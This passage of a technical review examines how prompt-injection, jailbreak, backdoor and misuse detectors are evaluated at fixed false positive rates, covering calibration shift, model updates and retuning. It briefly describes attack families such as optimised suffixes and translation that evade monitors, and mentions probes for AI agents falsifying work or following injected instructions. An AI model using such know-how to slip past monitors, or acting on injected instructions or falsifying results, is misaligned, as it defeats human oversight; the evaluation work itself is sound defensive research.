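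Half a point of bias is small compared with the effect of chance. *FARE* (2026), a paper on catching services that secretly switch image generators, gives the full distribution. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m independent harmless scores, and no scores tie, then

true FPR ~ Beta(r, m + 1 − r), with mean r ÷ (m + 1)

With m = 200 and r = 11, the standard deviation of the true FPR is 1.6 percentage points. The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p) ÷ m), gives 1.5 points for an FPR of 5%. The true FPR will be between 2.8% and 9.0% about 95% of the time. If a detector's attack scores average two points above its harmless scores, as in the first Gaussian example, its detection rate is about 53% at the lower FPR and 75% at the higher, and a paper would report either one as the result at a 5% FPR.

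*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) derives the same distribution for tests of whether a language model has memorised a text. It also shows that tied scores can only make the test more conservative.

Using more harmless inputs narrows the range of the true FPR, but strict targets require very many of them. *FARE* calculates that with 10,000 images and a target of 0.5%, the true FPR will be between 0.37% and 0.65% in 95% of cases. With a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.05% to 0.17%, so the highest value is more than three times the lowest.

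Researchers can't support a claim of a very low false positive rate with too few harmless samples. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that claiming a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmless samples, even with the threshold set at the highest score among them, because 299 is the smallest m for which 0.99^m ≤ 0.05. With 150 samples, the confidence is only 77.85%.

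Some papers acknowledge that they set thresholds on the same data they use to evaluate detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, sets each threshold at an FPR of 1% on the harmless inputs in its test data. It says that this "favors the detectors" and that a real deployment would have to choose the threshold in advance. One of its test sets has 585 harmless inputs. A threshold that flags five of them has an expected FPR very close to 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points if the inputs are independent, so chance is a bigger problem there than bias.

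The bias is often larger when the attacks also influence the threshold. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias for a medical questionnaire by drawing many small samples from a large group of patients. Choosing the best cutoff in each sample of 100 people overstated the detection rate by 6.4 points on average, and the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21. In samples of 1,000, the average overstatement was 1.8 points and the cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11. A cutoff of 8, fixed beforehand, gave results that matched, on average, those for the whole group.

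Even when researchers tune a threshold to an attack, an operator might have been able to find the same threshold without seeing that attack. The guardrail in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.25, which worked for two kinds of jailbreak but missed many prompts from a third, DrAttack. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught every DrAttack prompt. None of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so the paper reports no false positives from the change.

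The paper uses a threshold of 0.03, chosen after the DrAttack results were known, but an operator could have set a lower one using only the harmless prompts' scores. Only 1% of those prompts scored above 0.0087, so a threshold of 0.0087 would have given an FPR of 1% and also caught every DrAttack prompt. The operator would still need to check the FPR on new harmless prompts.

### The Gate AI benchmark

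*Gate AI* reports results at both a single threshold and matched thresholds, so readers can see how much matching changes the results. Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa, who wrote the report, are engineers at Constellation Network, which sells the detector. The company published the report in May 2026, when it announced the product.

Goehausen and Sousa tested the detector Gate on 12,111 samples from 16 public data sets. They trained it on four fifths of the samples, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every sample had a score. They then chose one threshold for all the data sets by taking the highest F1 among thresholds at which Gate flagged at most 1% of all harmless samples. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%.

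Constellation Network's launch post, *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), says that tuning the threshold on each data set would have raised the F1 figures by a few points. In the matched comparisons, the changes are uneven. The last column of the table gives Gate's F1 after the engineers reset its threshold to match the competitor's FPR on each data set.

| Data set | Competitor and its F1 | Gate at the single threshold | Matched FPR | Gate at the matched FPR |
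|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | JavelinGuard, 88.0% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| ILION-Bench | Lakera, 80.9% | 74.6% | 29.5% | 83.9% |
| ILION-Bench | ILION, 85.2% | 74.6% | 7.9% | 83.6% |
| deepset | Lakera, 82.3% | 90.8% | 0.7% | 88.7% |
| deepset | Vigil, 61.5% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 91.7% |

In the first two rows, Gate is behind at its single threshold and ahead after matching. Lakera's F1 on ILION-Bench came with an FPR of 29.5%, so comparing Gate with it at that rate is fair. But Constellation Network set an FPR limit of 1%, arguing that users start to ignore a detector with more false alarms. A customer who ran Gate at the advertised threshold would get the 74.6%.

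The table in *Gate AI* also favours Gate by omitting some comparisons. For competitors other than Lakera, it shows a matched result only if resetting the threshold raised Gate's F1, and omits the comparison if every available match would have lowered it. Readers therefore can't average the published changes to estimate the effect of matching.

*Gate AI* says that the double-dipping in its matched comparisons doesn't affect the main result, because the engineers chose the single threshold on separate validation data. But elsewhere it says they chose the threshold by searching the same held-out predictions that produced the main result. The bias is probably small, since one threshold has to serve 12,111 samples, but the pooled FPR of 1.0% is a target that the search met on those samples, not an independent measurement.

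The mix of data may also raise the pooled result. Some of the 16 data sets contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a detector can score higher by recognising which data set a prompt came from. When the engineers retrained Gate's final stage without the data set they were testing it on, the pooled F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%.

### When tuning changes the ranking

Giving each attack its own threshold can change which detector ranks first. The table compares three hypothetical detectors on two backdoored models, again assuming normally distributed scores with variance 1.

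| Detector | Mean harmless scores, models A and B | Mean attack scores, models A and B | Mean detection, 5% FPR on each model | Mean detection, one threshold, mean FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 63.9% | 55.6% |
| Y | 0 and 0 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Z | 0 and 1 | 1.9 and 2.9 | 60.1% | 52.1% |

X separates attacks from harmless inputs slightly better than Y does, so it performs better when the FPRs match on each model. But Y's scores on harmless inputs don't shift between models, so freezing the threshold doesn't reduce its performance, and it then beats X by 4.5 points. Z has the same ROC curves as Y, but its scores on harmless inputs shift as much as X's do, so it does worse than X in both comparisons.

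More generally, suppose one detector has the higher ROC curve against every attack. If the harmless scores of both detectors move in the same way, their frozen thresholds produce equal FPRs on each attack, and the better detector stays ahead. Freezing the thresholds can reverse the order only if their harmless scores move by different amounts. If the ROC curves cross, the order can reverse even when the scores move in the same way, because the detector that is better at an FPR of 5% may be worse at 1% and 9%.

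Pic and colleagues prove a similar condition for weather forecasts at several locations. One forecast remains better after pooling if, at every location, the thresholds being compared give it no more false alarms and no fewer hits than its rival. They also give an example in which pooling changes the order. Forecast A is better than forecast B at both of two locations, but B's scores at one location are twice as spread out. When they pool the results using two published methods for choosing thresholds across locations, the ROC curves cross, so B is better over part of the range.

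The same thing happened with real two-day temperature forecasts. At both grid points Pic and colleagues chose, HRES, a conventional European forecasting system, had a better curve than GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI system, but the pooled curves crossed. They propose two pooling methods that keep the order, but both use the recorded weather to adjust the forecasts at each location. These methods can make a comparison fairer, but an operator who doesn't yet know which inputs are attacks couldn't use them to set thresholds.

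Operators should choose X if they can recalibrate on clean inputs whenever the model changes, and Y if they have to keep the same threshold, even though Y's scores separate the inputs less well.

Choosing the best threshold for each attack can change how detectors rank, even if the scores on harmless inputs stay the same. In the accuracy table at the start of this section, the detector averages 90% with the best threshold for each attack and 80% with the best single threshold. A second detector with 85% accuracy on both attacks at one threshold would rank below the first when thresholds are tuned per attack, but above it when each detector has to use a single threshold.

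Rankings can also change because researchers tune some detectors and not others. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, chose thresholds on validation data for the detectors its developers trained, but left outside detectors at 0.5. The chosen threshold for one trained detector, a version of DeBERTa-v3, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs. An outside detector may have needed an equally large adjustment from 0.5.

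*PIDS-Bench* recommends comparing the two groups by AUROC instead. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors that scored best on threshold-free metrics did not always perform best at low FPRs.

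## Whether a false positive rate set in testing holds in use

Even a threshold set on harmless inputs alone gives the intended false positive rate (FPR) only on inputs that resemble the calibration set, and real users may write very differently from the people who wrote a test collection. Updating the model that a detector protects can also change the detector's scores. Either problem can move the actual FPR much further from the intended rate than sampling error would.

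### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when thresholds set on one kind of harmless prompt meet another. They tested four detectors that examine what happens inside a chatbot as it reads a prompt:

- MTK, which compares the prompt with its bank of stored prompts at several of the chatbot's layers
- GradSafe, which compares the prompt's gradients (the changes it would cause to the chatbot's weights in training) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts
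- HiddenDetect, which looks for internal activity associated with refusals
- a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the chatbot's internal activity

They also tested windowed perplexity, which measures only how unlikely a prompt's wording is. They ran all five detectors with four chatbots and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

They set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the actual rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot.

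| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations, and again in 19 of 20 on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, where the Dolly threshold was too strict. On new Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, so testing only on Dolly would not have revealed a problem.

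With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the realised FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 figures in the table are higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The kind of calibration prompt therefore mattered more than the number of prompts.

The thresholds for MTK and the linear probe were too low partly because their reference data also included Dolly prompts, which both detectors scored lower than real users' prompts. An operator could avoid this by calibrating on a source the detector has never seen. That would not have helped windowed perplexity, which has no reference data and still exceeded the target false positive rate on every chatbot.

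A comparison at equal FPRs on Dolly can therefore be unequal on real traffic. On Mistral, the linear probe caught 76.5% of attacks on average at its Dolly threshold and GradSafe caught 75.4%, which looks like a tie. But on ToxicChat the probe's FPR was 16.6% and GradSafe's was 30.4%. When Tehabsim and colleagues set both thresholds on ToxicChat instead, the probe caught 50.6% and GradSafe 35.0%. (They had to adapt GradSafe for Mistral, so its developers might have got better results.)

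### Detection after recalibration

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts largely removed the excess false alarms. MTK's realised FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier detection rates had depended on flagging far more than 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

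The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table gives MTK's detection rates for five of the twelve families at the ToxicChat threshold. SAA adds an optimised string of text to the end of a request, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves a template to put around the request. DrAttack splits the request into parts, and PAIR uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly.

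| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |

The AUROC was at least 0.85 for every figure in this table. For SAA on Llama-3 it was 0.918, although MTK detected only one of the 500 prompts. Most SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them.

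The SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts, but it caught 96.9% when they removed the added text and left only the requests, so the added text was preventing detection. Despite the added text, windowed perplexity caught every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four chatbots, even at an FPR of 1%. But it did poorly against fluent attacks, and its average detection rate over the twelve families was at most 17.1% at that FPR.

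The steep ROC curve discussed in earlier sections is for SAA on Llama-2, where the detection rate jumps from 11.4% at a realised FPR of 5.4% to 100% at 7.6%. In a test set of 500 harmless prompts, those FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. An operator couldn't rely on either detection rate, because a difference of only eleven false alarms separates missing most of the attacks from catching them all. On Llama-3, by contrast, a small change in the threshold made little difference, and MTK still missed nearly every SAA prompt.

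Detectors of other behaviour can be just as sensitive to small changes in FPR. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe that looks for signs that an AI agent has falsified something. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set for an FPR of 2% on neutral turns in a conversation, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. If the FPR of such a probe drifts by one percentage point in use, the published detection rate is a poor guide to its performance.

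At Tehabsim and colleagues' stricter target false positive rate of 1%, the best result for any of the four internal detectors on any chatbot was the linear probe's on Llama-3, where it caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK caught only 17.4% on the same chatbot, although it had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.962 versus 0.938) and caught more attacks at the 5% target.

MTK's figures also depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. Its developers' code draws the bank at random, using a fixed seed for each chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues tried about 50 other draws for each chatbot, and the developers' bank had the highest average AUROC on three chatbots and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about why. On Mistral, the 100% detection of SAA was unusual, since the median over 50 draws was 30.3%. Changing only the bank moved the rate anywhere between 0 and 100%.

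These experiments are good evidence that the choice of harmless prompts can matter a great deal, but they can't establish what FPR a particular company would see. ToxicChat and WildChat stand in for a company's traffic, and a program, not a person, labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless. The detection rates would probably be lower against a determined attacker, because all the attacks tested were already public and an attacker may adapt to a fixed detector. The rates also count some caught prompts that would have failed to get anything harmful out of the chatbot.

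### New tasks and new wording

A detector's inputs also change when it monitors AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in some of the material an agent reads. The monitors had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would follow them.

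Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged any run in which the agent went on to ignore the attacker. He set the thresholds on 100 calibration cases, adding a safety margin meant to keep the FPR below 10% with 95% confidence. On 75 test cases with different user tasks, one monitor's FPR was 18.7% and another's was 20.0%. The 18.7% is only 14 false alarms, but Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

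On two other benchmarks, the same procedure kept a probe's FPR below the 10% target, at 2.0% for recognising high-stakes messages and 8.7% for predicting refusals. A change of task can therefore push the FPR above its target, but doesn't always.

AgentDojo also shows why it matters what a false positive rate counts. A detector that checks an agent several times during a task has several chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an FPR of p and the checks are independent, then over n checks

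share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and ten checks per task, 40.1% of users with harmless tasks would get at least one false alarm, even though the detector's FPR per check would still be 5%. In practice, checks within a task tend to give similar results, which would reduce that share.

Test prompts and real ones also differ in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed badly when inputs shifted from short to long. The Google DeepMind team designed new kinds of probe for long inputs, but these generalised broadly only when they were also trained on varied data. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch misuse.

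Even if the FPR holds in use, the detection rate may not, because attackers' requests can differ from the harmful requests used in testing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set a threshold for each of seven detectors at an FPR of 1% on 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. It then kept those thresholds fixed and tested the detectors on 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. Llama Guard 3, a widely used text classifier, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

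The wording also affected the chatbot Gemma-4-31B, which answered only 12 of the requests when they were blunt but 340 when they were indirect. The detectors worked best on requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. Of the 340 indirect requests it answered, Llama Guard 3 caught 4% and the best detector caught 55%. A detection rate measured on blunt requests, at a threshold any operator could have set, would greatly overstate the protection the detectors provide.

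### Updates to the protected model

Backdoors can shift a detector's scores on harmless inputs, as TeCo showed, and so can ordinary model updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity and set each threshold for an FPR of 1%. They then replaced the model with a later version and left each probe and its threshold unchanged.

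The largest change came when Shire and Kim replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate doubled, from 39.6% to 79.1%, but when they reset the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%, it was 35.1%, lower than before the update. Someone who looked only at the rise in detection and the AUROC would therefore have thought that the update had helped the probe.

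The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. Most of these tests replaced a base model with one trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a company would normally make while a detector is in use. The next nine tests are more typical because they mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. In six of them, the FPR stayed between half and twice its old value, and in two it more than doubled.

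In the remaining test, an update from the first to the second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator might not notice such a failure, because users would complain less with fewer false positives. Checking the AUROC wouldn't help, as it fell by only 0.004.

Updates intended to make a model safer can raise a detector's false positive rate more than other updates do. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety data set and, separately, on general instructions. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times its target with the general data.

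A simple check catches most of these failures. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and counts how many the probe now flags. Over 156 combinations of model, data set and layer, this count identified 93.6% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on falls in AUROC. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases.

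Changes in training can also disrupt detectors that examine whole models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for backdoors without running the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word fragment in the vocabulary. A fragment that stands out compared with clean fine-tuned models may be part of a trigger. The harmless inputs for this detector are clean models, and Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among a held-out group of them.

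Those clean models had all been trained in the same way. When Khilar trained two more at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false alarms. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them. This reduced the false alarms from two in six clean models to none, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test.

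The correction needs only clean models, so a defender could apply it without knowing the attack. But six clean models are too few to establish a low FPR. Even with no false alarms among them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the FPR is 39%. The tests also do not cover every way an honest developer might train a model.

### Cisco's method for keeping the rate stable

Detectors also change. Security companies retrain them often, and a new version may score requests on a different scale. A customer who keeps the old threshold could suddenly have many more requests blocked. Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, gives the example of a customer who chose to block about one harmless request in 1,000. A retrained detector should not silently change that to one in 200 or one in 20,000.

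*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes in detail the company's solution, which is to convert each new version's scores to a fixed scale. Before a release, engineers run harmless inputs through the detector and work out the FPR at each possible threshold. They relabel the scores so that a threshold of 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. Customers keep their old thresholds, and one detector can serve both a customer who blocks at 0.5 and another who only records alerts at 0.3.

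This is a practical use of matched-FPR comparison. The threshold on the detector's original scores changes with every release, but it is calculated from harmless inputs alone. Berlin also compares the detection rates of candidate versions at the same FPR to decide which to release.

Berlin tested the method on a public collection of credit-card transactions. He fitted the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others:

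| Target FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The results are very close to the targets, though the last one rests on only 13 false alarms. This is expected, because the two sets of transactions are random samples from the same collection. The company was testing its own method and used a single fraud detector, so it didn't try the method on successive versions, on prompts or on traffic that had changed. Shire and Kim's experiments are closer to an independent test of the underlying idea. In their first nine tests, resetting a threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

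Cisco says its method depends on harmless traffic staying fairly constant between calibration and use. Berlin argues that it usually does, at least compared with attacks, which change whenever attackers learn what a detector catches. The failure of the Dolly thresholds doesn't refute him, since Dolly was never a sample of real users' traffic. Thresholds carried over better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real conversations. A company that calibrates on its own recent traffic should do better still. The assumption is weakest for a new product, which has no traffic yet, and for one whose users suddenly change, such as when it launches in another country.

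### Retuning after deployment

Companies monitor and adjust their detectors, so a test that freezes the threshold could underestimate how well a maintained detector works. This is largely true of false alarms, because companies have plenty of harmless traffic from the first day with which to adjust the threshold.

A company can measure false alarms before a detector affects any user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its jailbreak detectors on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month as a "shadow deployment", which records decisions without enforcing them. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so the FPR was at most about 0.05% if nearly all traffic was harmless.

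The system reaches this rate in two stages. A probe inside the chatbot passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, so the probe's own false alarms matter less. But the developers couldn't measure the detection rate on live traffic in the same way, because nobody knows how many attacks both stages missed. They had to measure robustness separately, by having people attack the system.

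Calibrating on live traffic also brings back the problem of attacks in the calibration set. Shire and Kim tested a method that adjusts the threshold after an update to keep the flagged share of all traffic the same. It worked well when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. When the harmful share rose to 25%, detection fell below 7%.

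Stored prompts are safer if the operator can be sure they are harmless. In the same study, replacing ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones reduced detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%. A 1% target allows only ten of the 1,000 prompts to be flagged, so the ten harmful prompts used the whole allowance.

The objection is weaker for detection. To tune a detector to a new attack, the operator needs examples, and can collect them only after someone has noticed the attack. Until then, the existing threshold and settings determine the detection rate. If a paper's detector is tuned on each attack in advance, the results show only how well it performs once the operator has examples to tune on.

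How much that period matters depends on how different the new attacks are. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares a detector trained on one month of data with one retrained every week and tested on the following week. At low FPRs, the detector trained once caught between 95.8% and 98.0% of later jailbreaks, and weekly retraining raised this to almost 100%. Retraining worked just as well with labels produced by the detector itself. Most of the later jailbreaks must have been similar enough to earlier ones for the old detector to catch them. In the SAA results on Llama-3, by contrast, a detector that does well on most attacks misses one family almost completely.

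Retuning for one attack can also make a detector worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in MTK's bank with prompts like SAA's, then reset the threshold to keep the FPR at 5%. Each figure below is an average over three banks.

| Chatbot | SAA before | SAA after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
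| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On three chatbots, the change greatly improved detection of SAA but lowered detection of the other attacks by four to eight points. Most operators would accept that tradeoff if SAA were common. On Mistral, the change made detection worse for SAA and much worse for all the other attacks. An operator who tested the new bank only on SAA, the attack that prompted the change, would have missed the losses on the others.

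Training a detector on a newly discovered weakness can increase false alarms. Karne fine-tuned a text classifier, Qwen3Guard, on harmful requests in all three wordings. Its detection rate on the requests that the chatbot answered rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Karne then added harmless requests in the same range of wordings to the training data and made other changes to reduce false alarms. The final detection rate was 89%.

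An operator can respond quickly to a new attack by lowering the detection threshold. For MTK on Llama-2, lowering it enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would catch every prompt in the SAA test set. But the operator can't lower it for SAA prompts alone, because the detector can't identify which prompts those are. In a service with a million harmless requests a day, the change would add about 22,000 false alarms daily.

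## Evaluation rules that fix the threshold in advance

Evaluators can test a detector as it would be used in service by choosing its threshold before running it on any attack. They still have to decide how to combine results from different attacks, and how to compare detectors whose false positive rates (FPRs) turn out to differ.

### The standard for spoofed biometrics

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a face, fingerprint or iris reader recognises spoofing. It calls spoofing a presentation attack, because someone presents a photograph, mask or other fake to the sensor. A genuine attempt is a bona fide presentation. Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, give the standard's names for the two kinds of error:

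- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, or 100% minus the detection rate.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects, which is the FPR.

Under the standard, testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack. Like separate EERs, this prevents good results on easy attacks from hiding poor results on hard ones. But both error rates depend on the threshold, and a researcher could still set a different threshold for each attack type. A fair test therefore also needs a rule for how the threshold is chosen.

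### Thresholds from a development set

Many researchers set the threshold on a validation (or development) set, which contains different people from the training and test sets. Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, did this with recordings of 51 people and more than 100 fakes and disguises. For each detector, they chose the threshold that rejected 1% of genuine faces in the validation set, then used the same threshold on the test set.

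The realised BPCER ranged from 0.0% to 9.5% and exceeded 1% in 11 of the 21 results. The validation set had only 145 genuine recordings of 14 people, with ten frames from each recording. If each frame was counted separately, as seems likely from the reported percentages, about 14 frames determined the threshold, and all of them could have come from two recordings of one person.

The detectors are hard to rank because their realised false positive rates differ. In the test with every type of attack, a network called MC-CNN missed 7.2% of attacks and rejected 6.0% of genuine faces. MC-PixBiS missed 9.4% of attacks and rejected no genuine faces, so it's unclear which network has the better scores.

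The attacks influenced the detectors but not the thresholds. Heusch and colleagues chose which infrared images to feed the networks by minimising the average of the two error rates on the validation set. They repeated this for each of three groups of attacks, and every attack type in the test set was also in the validation set. The results therefore don't show how well the networks would detect a new type of attack.

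In *Real Masks and Spoof Faces*, Fang, Damer and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the development set lacks something that appears later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they collected videos of 47 people with and without medical masks, and made attacks by filming printed photographs and tablet screens. They set each threshold to reject 10% of genuine faces in the development set. The training and development sets contained only bare faces in one test and also included masked faces in another. The table shows four of the seven detectors.

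| Detector | Bare faces rejected, no masks in development | Masked faces rejected, no masks in development | Masked faces rejected, masks in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBP, based on image texture | 1.8% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Inception, pre-trained on other images | 19.3% | 84.2% | 7.0% |
| Inception, trained from scratch | 7.0% | 48.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepPixBis | 19.3% | 29.0% | 24.6% |

The pre-trained Inception network rejected 84.2% of genuine people in masks at a threshold meant to reject 10%. Adding masks to the training and development sets cut this to 7.0%, but the network then missed 35.3% of printed photographs of bare faces, up from 10.3%. LBP rejected few masked people in the first test because it rejected few samples of any kind, and it missed between 68% and 80% of attacks.

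Even among the bare-faced results, some were far above the 10% target and others far below it. That development set had 30 genuine videos of ten people, so about three videos determined each threshold.

Fang and colleagues also left one attack, a real medical mask placed over a photograph or screen, out of the training and development sets. A pre-trained network called FASNet missed 26.7% of the masked photographs without examples of this attack and 5.9% with them. Without them, it also rejected slightly more genuine faces, so a stricter threshold for flagging attacks can't explain the extra misses. Leaving out a whole attack type tests the detector's settings as well as its threshold.

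### Scoring a detector by its worst attack type

Some evaluators use the highest of the separate APCERs as the overall score, so a developer can't make up for failing on one attack by doing well on the others. Heusch and colleagues compared a network that used colour images with MC-PixBiS, which used infrared, and their results for disguises show what this rule adds and what it leaves out.

| Disguise | Test recordings | Missed using colour | Missed using infrared |
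|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 36 | 69.3% | 0.6% |
| Makeup | 258 | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Tattoo | 24 | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| Wig | 26 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

Across all disguises, the colour network missed 21.0% and the infrared network 23.1%. Three quarters of the recordings were of makeup, which both networks detect fairly well, so these totals greatly understate how often they miss wigs. On its worst disguise type, the colour network missed 95.2% and the infrared network 95.7%.

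However, the worst-type scores make the networks look interchangeable, even though one detects tattoos and the other detects glasses. An operator who saw all four rows might well run both. Worst-type scoring also lets a single debatable category decide the result. Heusch and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a disguise is an attack at all, since the wearer may not be trying to pass as someone else.

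Taking the maximum also exaggerates the error when each type has few samples. If a detector's true miss rate is 10% on each of ten attack types, and the test has 25 samples of each, the highest of the ten observed miss rates will average about 20% by chance. Adding more small categories will make every detector look worse, so the highest rate needs an interval that accounts for selecting the maximum.

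### Requiring every attack on an image to be caught

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed a stricter rule for detectors of adversarial images, which takes the worst attack on each image instead of the worst attack overall:

1. Attack each test image in several ways, and discard the attempts that fail to fool the image classifier.
2. Run the detector on the remaining versions, with the same threshold for all of them.
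3. Count the image as caught only if the detector flags every version.
4. Repeat for every threshold to draw a ROC curve.

Their attacks search for small pixel changes that maximise one of four objectives. The usual objective, cross-entropy, pushes the image towards a wrong class. Gini impurity pushes it to where the classifier is least certain. KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance move the predicted probabilities as far as possible from the original ones.

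Three of the five detectors, NSS, KD-BU and LID, learn from examples of attacks. Granese and colleagues trained each of them on a single kind of attack and didn't retrain it for the others. All three did much worse than in their original papers, even without the new scoring rule.

The comparison is clearest for attacks with a limit on total pixel change, because each objective had one attack. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attack strengths.

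| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Gini impurity | Fisher-Rao | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.629 |
| KD-BU | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.698 | 0.509 |
| LID | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.889 | 0.691 | 0.508 |
| FS | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.929 | 0.754 |
| MagNet | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.496 |

LID scores at least 0.691 on each attack alone but only 0.508 on the combination, which is about the same as guessing. Granese and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which assumed a single known attack, were highly biased. But the combined test makes two changes at once, since it applies one threshold to all the attacks and also requires the detector to catch every one of them.

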